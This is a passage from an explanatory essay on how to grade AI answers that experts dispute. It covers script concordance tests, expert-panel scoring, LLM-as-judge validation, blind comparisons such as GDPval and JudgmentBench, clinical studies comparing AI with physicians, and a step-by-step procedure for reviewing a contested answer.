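| Unsound look-alike | Advises waiting because drugs don't work below 140/90 | It loses the points for weighing benefit and harm |
| Follow-on error | Misreads the risk as 14% and plans consistently for a high-risk patient | It changes only as the examiner's rule allows |
| New error | Makes the same misreading, then gives ten times the usual dose | It falls further |

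The sound alternative and the look-alike should differ only in the reason they give, so that length and style can't explain a difference in their marks. If a benchmark has 50 such pairs, a judge that credits 45 alternatives and 40 look-alikes is accepting almost anything that seems professional. One that credits five alternatives and no look-alikes is mostly following the key. A useful judge might credit 45 alternatives and five look-alikes. The benchmark's makers should publish both counts, because a judge can do well on one of them just by accepting every answer or rejecting every answer.

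Fifty pairs would give only a rough estimate. A judge that credited 40 of 50 sound alternatives could have a true rate between about 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to reject a judge that just follows the key, but not to choose between two good ones.

Experts would have to confirm that each alternative is sound and each look-alike is not, and they won't always agree. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on whether the inserted error could change the diagnosis or treatment in only 69% of the pairs. When experts disagree about a variant, the makers can set a range of acceptable marks for it. They should also ask someone who would give the alternative advice to write it. An American cardiologist's version of the European argument may be weaker than a European colleague's, and a judge could then be right to mark it down.

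## Scoring against a panel of experts

When experts disagree about a question, a benchmark's makers usually pick one answer, rewrite the question or drop it. Panel scoring keeps the disagreement by giving credit according to how a group of experts answered. Medical educators have used a test of this kind for more than two decades, and its strengths and faults are relevant to marking AI.

### The script concordance test

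The script concordance test measures whether a candidate interprets new information as experienced doctors do. A "script" is the network of knowledge about an illness that a doctor calls on when a patient seems to have it. Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues (2005), in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, describe a version for French urologists. In one vignette, a 25-year-old man has fallen off a motorcycle and broken his pelvis. The question proposes a diagnosis, a torn urethra, and adds a finding, bleeding from the urethra. The candidate then chooses what the finding does to the diagnosis:

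- −2: almost rules it out
- −1: makes it less probable
- 0: has no effect
- +1: makes it more probable
- +2: leaves no other possibility

Other questions propose a test or a treatment and use a scale from "contraindicated" to "necessary". The writers leave out facts on purpose so that even an expert can't be sure of a single solution.

A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and their answers become the key. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Sibert and colleagues give the example of ten experts who split 6, 3 and 1:

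| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = about 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit, as a percentage. Only someone who always gives the most popular answer can score 100%, and few experts would do that. If ten more experts split the same way on this question, their average credit would be 0.77. A score of 70% can therefore be much closer to an expert's level than it looks.

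Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing such tests, argue that some disagreement among the experts is useful, because questions that divide them are better at telling experienced candidates from inexperienced ones. They regard very wide disagreement as noise and advise leaving those questions out. Most exams, by contrast, treat a question that divides the experts as a bad question. The panellists answer alone, so a senior colleague can't persuade the others to change their answers.

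### Who sits on the panel

For important exams, Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panellists. Having more than 20 adds little, and having fewer than 10 makes the scores less dependable. They also say the panel should represent the profession the candidate wants to join. If the test covers family doctors' knowledge of gynaecology, the panel could consist of family doctors or gynaecologists, depending on the test's purpose.

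The answer key can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose ten American cardiologists consider our patient at 135/85. Nine would start medication and one would wait, so "No medication yet" earns 1/9, or 0.11. If the organisers replace four of the nine with Europeans who would wait, the panel splits five to five and the same answer earns full credit.

Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, measured a subtler effect. In France, 985 students answered 30 questions on cardiology and emergency medicine. After excluding 50 who had left at least five questions blank, the researchers scored the same answers against panels with different amounts of experience. The table gives the students' median scores:

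| Panel size | Residents | Up to about five years after residency | More than about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| 15 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 62.5 |

Students scored lower when the panel was more experienced. Peyrony and colleagues call the differences weak, which is true for the typical student, but some students' scores changed more. When the most experienced doctors replaced the residents, most students' scores changed by between a loss of 11.5 points and a gain of 4. With a pass mark of 60, a student who scored 65 under the residents could fail under the most experienced doctors.

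The lower scores don't show that the experienced panel was better. Students may think more like residents, who have only recently left medical school. The residents may also have disagreed more, which would have spread partial credit over more answers. And the researchers drew each panel at random only once, so the 62.5 from ten experienced doctors could partly be luck.

### Popular answers and correct answers

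In the best-known criticism of the test, *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) first object that the scoring rule can contradict itself. If five urologists say that a finding makes a torn urethra more likely and five say less likely, both answers earn full credit. But the finding can't do both, so at least half the panel is wrong. The number of experts who choose an answer is evidence that it is correct, but not proof.

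This objection is strongest for diagnoses, where there is a fact to find. When the question is whether a treatment has become more or less useful, two doctors can agree on the facts but weigh the patient's interests differently. The test uses the same formula to give credit for both kinds of disagreement.

In a reanalysis of an earlier test's results, Lineberry and colleagues also found that candidates could have raised their scores sharply by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of them. One reason is that experts who lean towards +1 may give a higher or lower answer, while those who lean towards +2 can only give a lower one. Test writers also tend to drop questions on which the panel agrees, and those often have extreme answers.

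Their third objection is that most studies of the test's reliability ignored differences between panels and between one sitting and the next. They concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring.

The test's defenders point to evidence that scores rise with clinical experience, which would be surprising if the test measured only a habit of choosing answers near the middle of the scale. In a guide published before the criticism, Fournier and colleagues advised test writers to spread the panel's answers over the whole scale. They also wrote that an answer of 0 is no "shelter" for candidates without an opinion, because it takes experience to know that a finding doesn't matter.

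These replies only partly succeed. Peyrony and colleagues balanced their questions to stop students gaining from middling answers, but their 75 experts still chose 0 about 30% of the time and the two extremes together only 17%. A student who always answered 0 would have agreed with an average of 22 experts per question, while one who always answered +2 would have agreed with five. Students who had done a placement in cardiology or emergency medicine also scored no better than the rest, although Peyrony and colleagues suggest the questions may have been too general to reveal a difference.

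### What happened when AI systems took the test

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the questions came from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, collected in several countries, and the answer key for each question came from an expert panel. The researchers compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors).

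They tested ten models in the published version. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives five of the scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models, especially those trained to reason at length before answering, chose the ends of the scale too often. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest among the models, so such training doesn't always produce a low score.

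The scoring rule may account for some of the gap. On the question that split ten experts 6, 3 and 1, an AI that answers +2 earns half a point, even though nine of the ten also thought the diagnosis had become more likely. Researchers could check this by merging +1 with +2 and −1 with −2 and rescoring everyone. The models would then catch up with the doctors if most of their problem is how strongly they express a view, but stay behind if they are getting the direction wrong.

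One result suggests the models would stay behind. The Gateway's interview with McCoy, *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, reports that 30% of the questions contained a "red herring", a finding that should change nothing. The models treated these findings as significant about 90% of the time. Merging the scale wouldn't help an AI that answers +1 when the experts answer 0. An AI that makes this mistake in a clinic could change a patient's treatment because of an irrelevant test result.

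These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on the same 750 questions as part of a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer but also no longer the latest. The suite ranks models by how often they outscore one another across many benchmarks, which can't show whether any of them has caught up with physicians on this test. A different kind of test gives a hint. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, about a study of 21 models, reports that chatbots have become better at diagnosis when they have all the facts but still do poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information is missing.

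### Accepting more than one mark

In the script concordance test, each expert gives one answer, so the scoring can't distinguish an expert who thinks the alternative is wrong from one who slightly prefers her own choice. The answer given by Dr Randall, the psychiatrist in the *Bolam* case, would have counted against colleagues who practised differently, even though he accepted their practice.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that more than one mark is reasonable under the grading instructions. They propose asking graders for every mark they would consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Suppose ten cardiologists grade "no medication yet":

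| Marks the cardiologist considers reasonable | Mark she gives if she must choose one | Number of cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fail only | Fail | 5 |
| Pass or fail | Fail | 4 |
| Pass only | Pass | 1 |

If each of the ten experts must choose one mark, nine would fail the answer and one would pass it. But five of the ten consider a pass reasonable, so a benchmark that accepts any mark at least three experts consider reasonable would accept both a pass and a fail.

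The difference also affects the choice of an LLM judge. Suppose "pass" and "fail" are both reasonable marks for 40 of 100 answers, and the experts choose "fail" for all 40 when they have to pick one. The first judge also rates both marks as reasonable but picks "pass", so it seems to disagree with the experts 40% of the time. The second judge wrongly rates only "fail" as reasonable for all 40, and it makes five plain mistakes on the other answers. It seems to disagree only 5% of the time, so the benchmark's makers would choose it, although the first judge's ratings are closer to the experts' views. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models on 11 grading tasks and found that single marks could lead researchers to choose a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one they would have chosen using response sets.

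*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with the St. Gallen panel, a group of international breast cancer experts. The models agreed with the panel's first choice 54% to 64% of the time. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers also accepted the panel's second choice and left out questions with only two options. Some of that rise is automatic, because a random guess on a four-option question matches one accepted answer 25% of the time and either of two accepted answers 50% of the time.

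Using a set of acceptable marks also avoids a problem with averages, which can land on a mark no expert gave. For the Thai bar answer that examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, the set would include those three marks but not 5, which is close to their average. However, experts may call a mark reasonable out of politeness, so they should have to give a reason for each one they list.

### Can an LLM judge replace a panel member?

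Panels take time to recruit, and Hudon, a psychiatrist at the University of Montreal, has studied whether language models could replace the experts in a script concordance test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a way to check whether a model is a fair substitute, by testing whether it agrees with the other experts about as well as the expert it would replace does.

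Suppose three cardiologists and an LLM judge mark the same 100 answers:

1. The researchers set aside the first cardiologist and use the other two as the standard.
2. For each answer, they check whether her mark or the judge's is closer to the marks of those two. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Suppose she wins or ties on 88 answers and the judge on 80. Because a judge costs much less than an expert, it gets an allowance, for which Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the humans are experts. The judge therefore needs more than 68, and a significance test checks that its margin isn't luck.
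4. The researchers repeat this for the other two cardiologists. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the three.

*BenGER* used this kind of comparison to find that a judge could stand in for some reviewers of German case solutions but not others. The test is stricter than checking whether a judge's marks are close to the panel's average, because it accounts for how well the experts agree with each other. But a judge that shares the panel's mistakes will pass easily, since it is scored only against the other experts' marks.

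### Working out the key from the answers

Anthropologists often study what a community believes without having an answer key. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory, which infers both the key and each person's knowledge of it from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. The theory assumes that everyone is answering from the same key, that people answer independently, and that the questions are about equally hard.

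Take three experts who answer many yes-or-no questions. Each has a competence, D, which is the probability that she knows the answer. If she doesn't know, she guesses and is right half the time. Two experts then agree more often than chance only because both sometimes know the answer, and this gives a simple formula:

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Suppose the first and second experts agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. We can calculate each expert's competence from these products without knowing the correct answers. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so the first expert's competence is 0.8. The others' are 0.6 and 0.5.

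The theory then gives more weight to the more competent experts. Counting lucky guesses, the three are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, or odds of 9, 4 and 3 to 1. If the first says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 9 for yes against 4 × 3 = 12 for no. The inferred key is "no", with a probability of only 57%. The question needs another look, which a simple two-to-one majority vote wouldn't reveal.

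The theory also includes a check on whether the experts share one key. If they do, differences in competence should explain nearly all the agreement between them. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for separate patterns in the agreement. The usual rule is that the strongest pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next.

This rule can miss a divided profession. Suppose half of a panel follows the American guideline and half the European, and all are equally competent. If the guidelines differ on 20% of the questions, the first pattern is about four times as strong as the second (80/20), and the panel passes. If they differ on 30%, the ratio is about 2.3 (70/30), and the panel fails. A test made up mostly of questions on which the guidelines agree can therefore hide the division. Anders and Batchelder (2012) extended the theory to estimate several answer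 keys at once, which would suit this panel better.

### A sound view held by one expert in ten

Now suppose that nine of ten cardiologists would start medication, that the tenth would wait, and that her reasons are good. The methods treat an AI that answers "no medication yet" very differently:

| Method | What happens to "no medication yet" |
|---|---|
| One key, set by majority vote | Scores 0 |
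| Script concordance test | Scores 1/9, or 0.11 |
| Set of accepted marks | Passes if enough of the other nine also consider a pass reasonable |
| Alternative annotator test | Gets no mark, but the test can approve a judge that always rejects it |
| Cultural consensus theory | Almost certainly doesn't match the inferred key |

The 0.11 doesn't measure how sound the answer is. If the nine had instead split five to four between starting a drug now and starting it in three months, waiting a year would still have had one supporter but would have earned 1/5, or 0.2. It would have earned nothing if no panelist had chosen it. If one cardiologist in ten holds a view, a random panel of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 20 has a 12% chance.

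The alternative annotator test may not show how a judge treats a lone dissenter's view. Suppose ten experts mark 100 answers, agree on 90 and split nine to one on the rest, always with the same dissenter. A judge that follows the nine passes, but so does one that always follows the dissenter, because it does worse than each of the nine on only ten answers, which is within the allowance of 20. The benchmark's makers would have to look at those ten answers separately to tell the two judges apart.

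Under cultural consensus theory, the dissenter can look like a weaker doctor than she is. If her competence is 0.8 but her tradition gives a different answer from her colleagues' on a fifth of yes-or-no questions, her estimated competence is only 0.48. The check for a second answer key doesn't help, because no one else on the panel shares her pattern of answers. If the panel included a second cardiologist from her tradition, their unusually close agreement would begin to reveal the second key.

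Only the set of accepted marks records what the other experts think of her view. They may still reject it because they don't know the argument for it. The makers could show the other nine her written reasons and ask again. If five now call waiting reasonable, the original vote understated the support for it. If all nine find the same flaw in her reasons, even 0.11 was too high.

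## Comparing answers blind and checking outcomes

Panel scoring still compares the AI's answer with what experts said beforehand. In a blind comparison, experts choose the better of two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. Neither piece is treated as the answer key, so an AI can win with a plan that nobody anticipated. Even if the experts reject the plan, it may turn out to work, and that would be evidence in its favour.

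### From choices to a scale

Researchers call the first method comparative judgement. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can give one of them a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn such choices into a scale, gives each answer a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

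Suppose graders prefer plan A to plan B three times in four, and B to C two times in three. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results. The model then predicts that A would beat C six times in seven, even if no grader compared the two.

The model assumes that all graders look for the same kind of quality. If they don't, an answer's strength depends on who is on the panel, just as its credit does in the script concordance test.

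### GDPval: professionals choose between human and AI work

The best-known blind comparison of AI and professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and mechanical engineers. Each task comes with work by a human professional. The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14.

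Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. The 14-year average describes the writers, not these graders. Patwardhan and colleagues asked the graders to choose which piece of work better fulfilled the request and to explain their choice. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each AI system attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per system.

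Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one called a tie. Picking winners by coin toss would have produced 50% agreement. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a piece of work, though the average over many tasks is much steadier.

In the 2025 results, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. By April 2026, the figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so they don't mean GPT-5.5's work was better 84.9% of the time.

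More recent results mostly compare AI systems with each other. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of AI models compares the systems' work on the 220 public tasks, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess.

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857. The margin of error is about 25 points, so they are effectively tied. The scale fixes another AI system, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that system means it should win about 82% of their comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a lawyer or a nurse would accept the work of either.

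### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers, with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blind comparison works better than a rubric, which GDPval doesn't show. It used 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial law, such as summarising a court order or redrafting a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each task. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level using a rubric written by legal experts. On others, the lawyer chose the better answer from each pair.

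| | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | .908 | .150 |
| Pairs in which the lawyer favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first two rows describe the same judgements. The gap looks much larger in the first because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If 17 people are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. So .91 against .15 fairly describes what a large panel would recover, but the second row is more relevant to someone with only one lawyer to do the marking.

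The rubrics did badly partly because the better and the worse answer got the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons of individual criteria.

But we should be careful about calling the levels "quality". They record what Yang and colleagues told the AI to write, and choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers had the AI rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the "excellent" ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

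Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. The excellent answers originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance, and reversing the lengths lowered their win rate by 26.7 points. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, length accounts for 13.3 points of the original advantage (half the drop), or about two-thirds of it. Longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, so this may not all be bias. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length.

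The levels have another limitation that matters more for disputed answers. The instructions raised depth, precision, completeness and three other qualities together, so the lawyers mostly chose between fuller and thinner versions of the same sort of work. Because they weren't asked to choose between two sound but opposed conclusions, the study doesn't show whether a lawyer who thinks the emails formed a contract would fairly judge a good argument that they didn't.

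Nagl accepts that comparing pairs recovered the order better but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams, because a candidate can see and contest each criterion. A candidate who is told only that another answer was better has little to contest. A grader could combine the two methods by choosing between the answers first and then using the rubric to explain the choice.

### What a preference can hide

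Style can influence a choice even when length doesn't. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that mainly told it to check its formatting, and picked the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client may be right to care about a readable slide, but the higher win rate doesn't show that the AI got better at accounting.

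Picking the better of two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough. Suppose two answers both tell the fifty-year-old with a confirmed blood pressure of 165/105 to go without treatment, and one explains it more clearly. A grader who has to pick a winner will pick the clearer one, so dangerous advice counts as a win.

Losing answers vary just as much. Patwardhan and colleagues showed new graders a sample of GPT-5's losses. The graders rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. They thought another 23% were better than the human work after all, and roughly half were acceptable but weaker. An answer key should give the acceptable answers at least some credit, but the comparison counts them all as losses.

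Blinding doesn't remove a grader's loyalty to her own tradition either, because it hides who wrote an answer but not what it recommends. An American cardiologist who sees "start medication" and "no medication yet" without the writers' names can still tell which follows her guideline. In the panel of ten where five thought an answer recommending waiting could reasonably pass, nine would probably still choose medication in a blind comparison.

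Graders can sometimes guess who wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Graders could avoid much of this by saying first whether a competent colleague could give each answer, and only then which they prefer.

### Move 37

Experts sometimes reject an answer and events prove them wrong. The board game Go is a clear example because every game has a winner. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally believed gave the opponent too much territory. The move startled professional commentators, and some thought at first that it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it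 at about one in 10,000.

A panel of professionals choosing the best move during the game would almost certainly have given AlphaGo's move no credit, but AlphaGo won the game and took the match four games to one.

However, the win alone doesn't prove that move 37 was good. AlphaGo played about a hundred moves in that game and might have won without this one. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move, move 78, after which AlphaGo blundered and lost. Players who later analysed the position found that the right reply would have defeated Lee's move, so it worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly.

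Later research is better evidence that professionals had been too quick to reject unusual moves. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became better.

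Since a program did the scoring, players who copied programs would score well almost by definition. But such programs beat every human, so their evaluations of moves deserve some weight. Researchers can also have a program play on from the same position thousands of times with each of two moves and compare how often each wins, whereas doctors can't return a patient to the same starting point to compare two treatments.

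### When an AI and a doctor disagree

Medical researchers have both compared answers blind and checked outcomes. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points, from arrival to admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from an AI.

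| Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding mostly worked. One reviewer said "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But the first reviewer correctly identified the source of 15.2%, so nearly all of that reviewer's guesses were right. The two reviewers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

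The two physicians in the table were giving second opinions, so this isn't a review of cases in which an AI contradicted the doctor in charge. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a review. It covers 461 video appointments at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, in which an AI questioned each patient and suggested a diagnosis and treatment before the physician took over. The AI and the physician made the same recommendations in 56.8% of visits.

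Experienced physicians then rated both sets of recommendations. They rated the AI's higher in 20.8% of visits, the treating physician's higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%. Assuming they rated matching recommendations equally, they also gave equal ratings in about a quarter of the visits where the recommendations differed. Many of those differences are presumably between defensible alternatives, though two equally poor recommendations would also get equal ratings.

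The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, the company that makes it, funded the study. It is also unclear how often the treating physicians had looked at the AI's suggestions, which might have led them to agree with it more. The results are a reason to take an AI's disagreement with a doctor seriously, but they don't show what happened to the patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the Nairobi study, did follow patients. It covered 39,849 visits to clinicians, some of whom had an AI that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the AI. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily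 be due to chance.

These results are consistent with each other. Most people who visit a clinic recover within eight days whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in care barely changes how many recover in that time. A study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Nairobi.

### Why a single outcome proves little

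Results from thousands of patients can leave the question open, so one patient's outcome can hardly settle it. The man at 135/85, for example, has a 4% risk of developing heart disease over ten years. Suppose a drug would lower that risk to 3%. If he follows the AI's advice to wait, he has a 96% chance of staying well, and the advice will then look right even if the drug was worth taking. If he becomes ill, the advice will look wrong, but three in four such cases would have happened on the drug too.

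Both cardiologists can accept that the man's risk is 4% if he waits. They disagree about whether a drug would lower it enough to matter. Watching him wait doesn't test that, because nobody can also see how the same man would have done on the drug.

The same problem arises when an AI and a doctor disagree in a hospital. Suppose the AI advises sending a patient home, but the doctor admits her and she recovers. The admission may have saved her, or she might have recovered at home. Comparing her with patients whom doctors sent home won't help much, because doctors tend to admit sicker patients.

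Diagnoses are easier to check than treatments. If the AI suspects a blood clot in the lung and the doctor suspects pneumonia, a scan the next day may show who was right, no matter which of them decided the treatment. But a grader should still judge both answers on the facts available at the time, as with the treatment in *Bolam*.

In law, the result of a case is an even poorer guide to the quality of a brief. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or the judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law plainly favours the client.

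A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by giving each treatment to a large group and comparing the averages. But it would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 4% to 3%, and it would take ten years. By then the guideline, the drug and the AI would probably all have changed.

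## Deciding a disputed answer step by step

Graders can't wait ten years for a trial before they mark the answer about the man at 135/85. They have to decide with the evidence available now, and a fixed order of steps makes it more likely that two graders will reach the same mark:

1. Establish what the task specified.
2. Hide who wrote the answer and what mark it first received.
3. Check the facts and any fixed constraints, such as laws, doses and deadlines.
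4. Find out which body of practice supports the answer, and for what reasons.
5. Check that the answer is consistent, and look for foreseeable harm.
6. Consult an expert from that body of practice.
7. Choose between full credit, partial credit, no credit and withdrawing the question.
8. Amend the key and re-mark every answer the change affects.

A grader can stop as soon as one step settles the dispute. For our patient, the key reads "start medication" and the AI answers "no medication yet", because his risk is low and a drug would prevent very little.

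### What the task specified

The question names no country or guideline, so an AI that follows European practice hasn't ignored an instruction. If the question had included the words "under the 2025 US guideline", the grader would mark the answer wrong and go no further.

Graders should also settle the marking rules at this point. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), two people graded the same ten chat-based exams and gave the same grade on six. They were two grades apart on one exam, partly because one averaged the grades for its parts and the other used the lowest. Applying a single rule halved the disagreement. For our patient, the grader needs to know whether the benchmark uses the nine-point rubric or marks answers right or wrong.

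### Hiding the author and the first mark

Next, someone other than the grader removes the author's name and the first mark. It also helps to label "start medication" and "no medication yet" as answers A and B, without showing which is the key.

Removing the old mark before a judge reviews the answer is safer than telling the judge to ignore it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 relabelled 222 business messages that an automatic classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the old label and a note that this was a second attempt. A warning to ignore such information prevented a loss of accuracy in another part of the experiment, but it didn't help when the model had to give a numerical score.

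The stated source of a text can matter even more. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study of language models in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when the researchers attributed the same text to a different source.

People are also influenced by who gave the first mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, with each part already labelled correct or incorrect. Their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and the gap was 22% larger when they thought an AI had. When the work deserved only 2, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought the 5 came from a colleague or an AI. Teachers who check an AI's marking may therefore be worst at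 correcting marks that are too low, which sound but unexpected answers tend to receive.

### Facts, support and possible harm

The grader now compares the answer with the question. The man has no other illness and a low risk of heart disease, as the AI assumed. If his ten-year risk is 4% and a drug would lower it to 3%, a hundred such men would have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one case. "Very little" fairly describes that benefit, though a doctor could still think it worth having.

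A reviewer should start from the question, because an answer can seem correct on its own terms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked at reviews in which an AI had wrongly endorsed another AI's answer. In 85% to 100% of them, the reviewer had accepted the answer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that.

The European guideline supports waiting. The grader should open it and confirm that it covers this patient, since an AI can cite a real document for something that isn't in it. The AI's reason also matches the guideline's, because both depend on the patient's risk.

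The plan is also consistent. It would be inconsistent if the AI advised against a drug and then ordered a blood test for the drug's side effects. The main foreseeable harm is that his blood pressure rises unnoticed before his next check in a year. The AI named no reading that should bring him back sooner, but this omission doesn't make waiting unsafe, because he can start the drug later. For the fifty-year-old at 165/105, the grader would stop here and give no credit.

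### Consulting someone who might give that answer

A European cardiologist can say whether her colleagues would wait with this patient or whether the AI has read the guideline too literally. The grader should ask her whether a competent colleague could give this answer on these facts, and what the best objection to it is. An expert can be too loyal to her own tradition, so the grader should ask an American cardiologist the same two questions. The answer is still defensible if the American says only that he would prescribe the drug, but it may not be if he points out that the AI overlooked a fact in the question.

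Both experts should see the full case but not an AI's verdict on it. In an experiment with professional radiologists, information about the patient's case improved their performance, but an AI's predictions did not improve it on average (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*).

The experts should also write down their own marks before seeing anyone else's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved their own estimates about halfway towards it on average, and further under time pressure.

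A second opinion can still be useful afterwards. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Some of the AI's scores were planted errors, and the experts were fairly good at spotting them. If a planted error were paired with a good score, the experts' ratings would correctly identify the error about 77% of the time.

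### How sure the grader has to be

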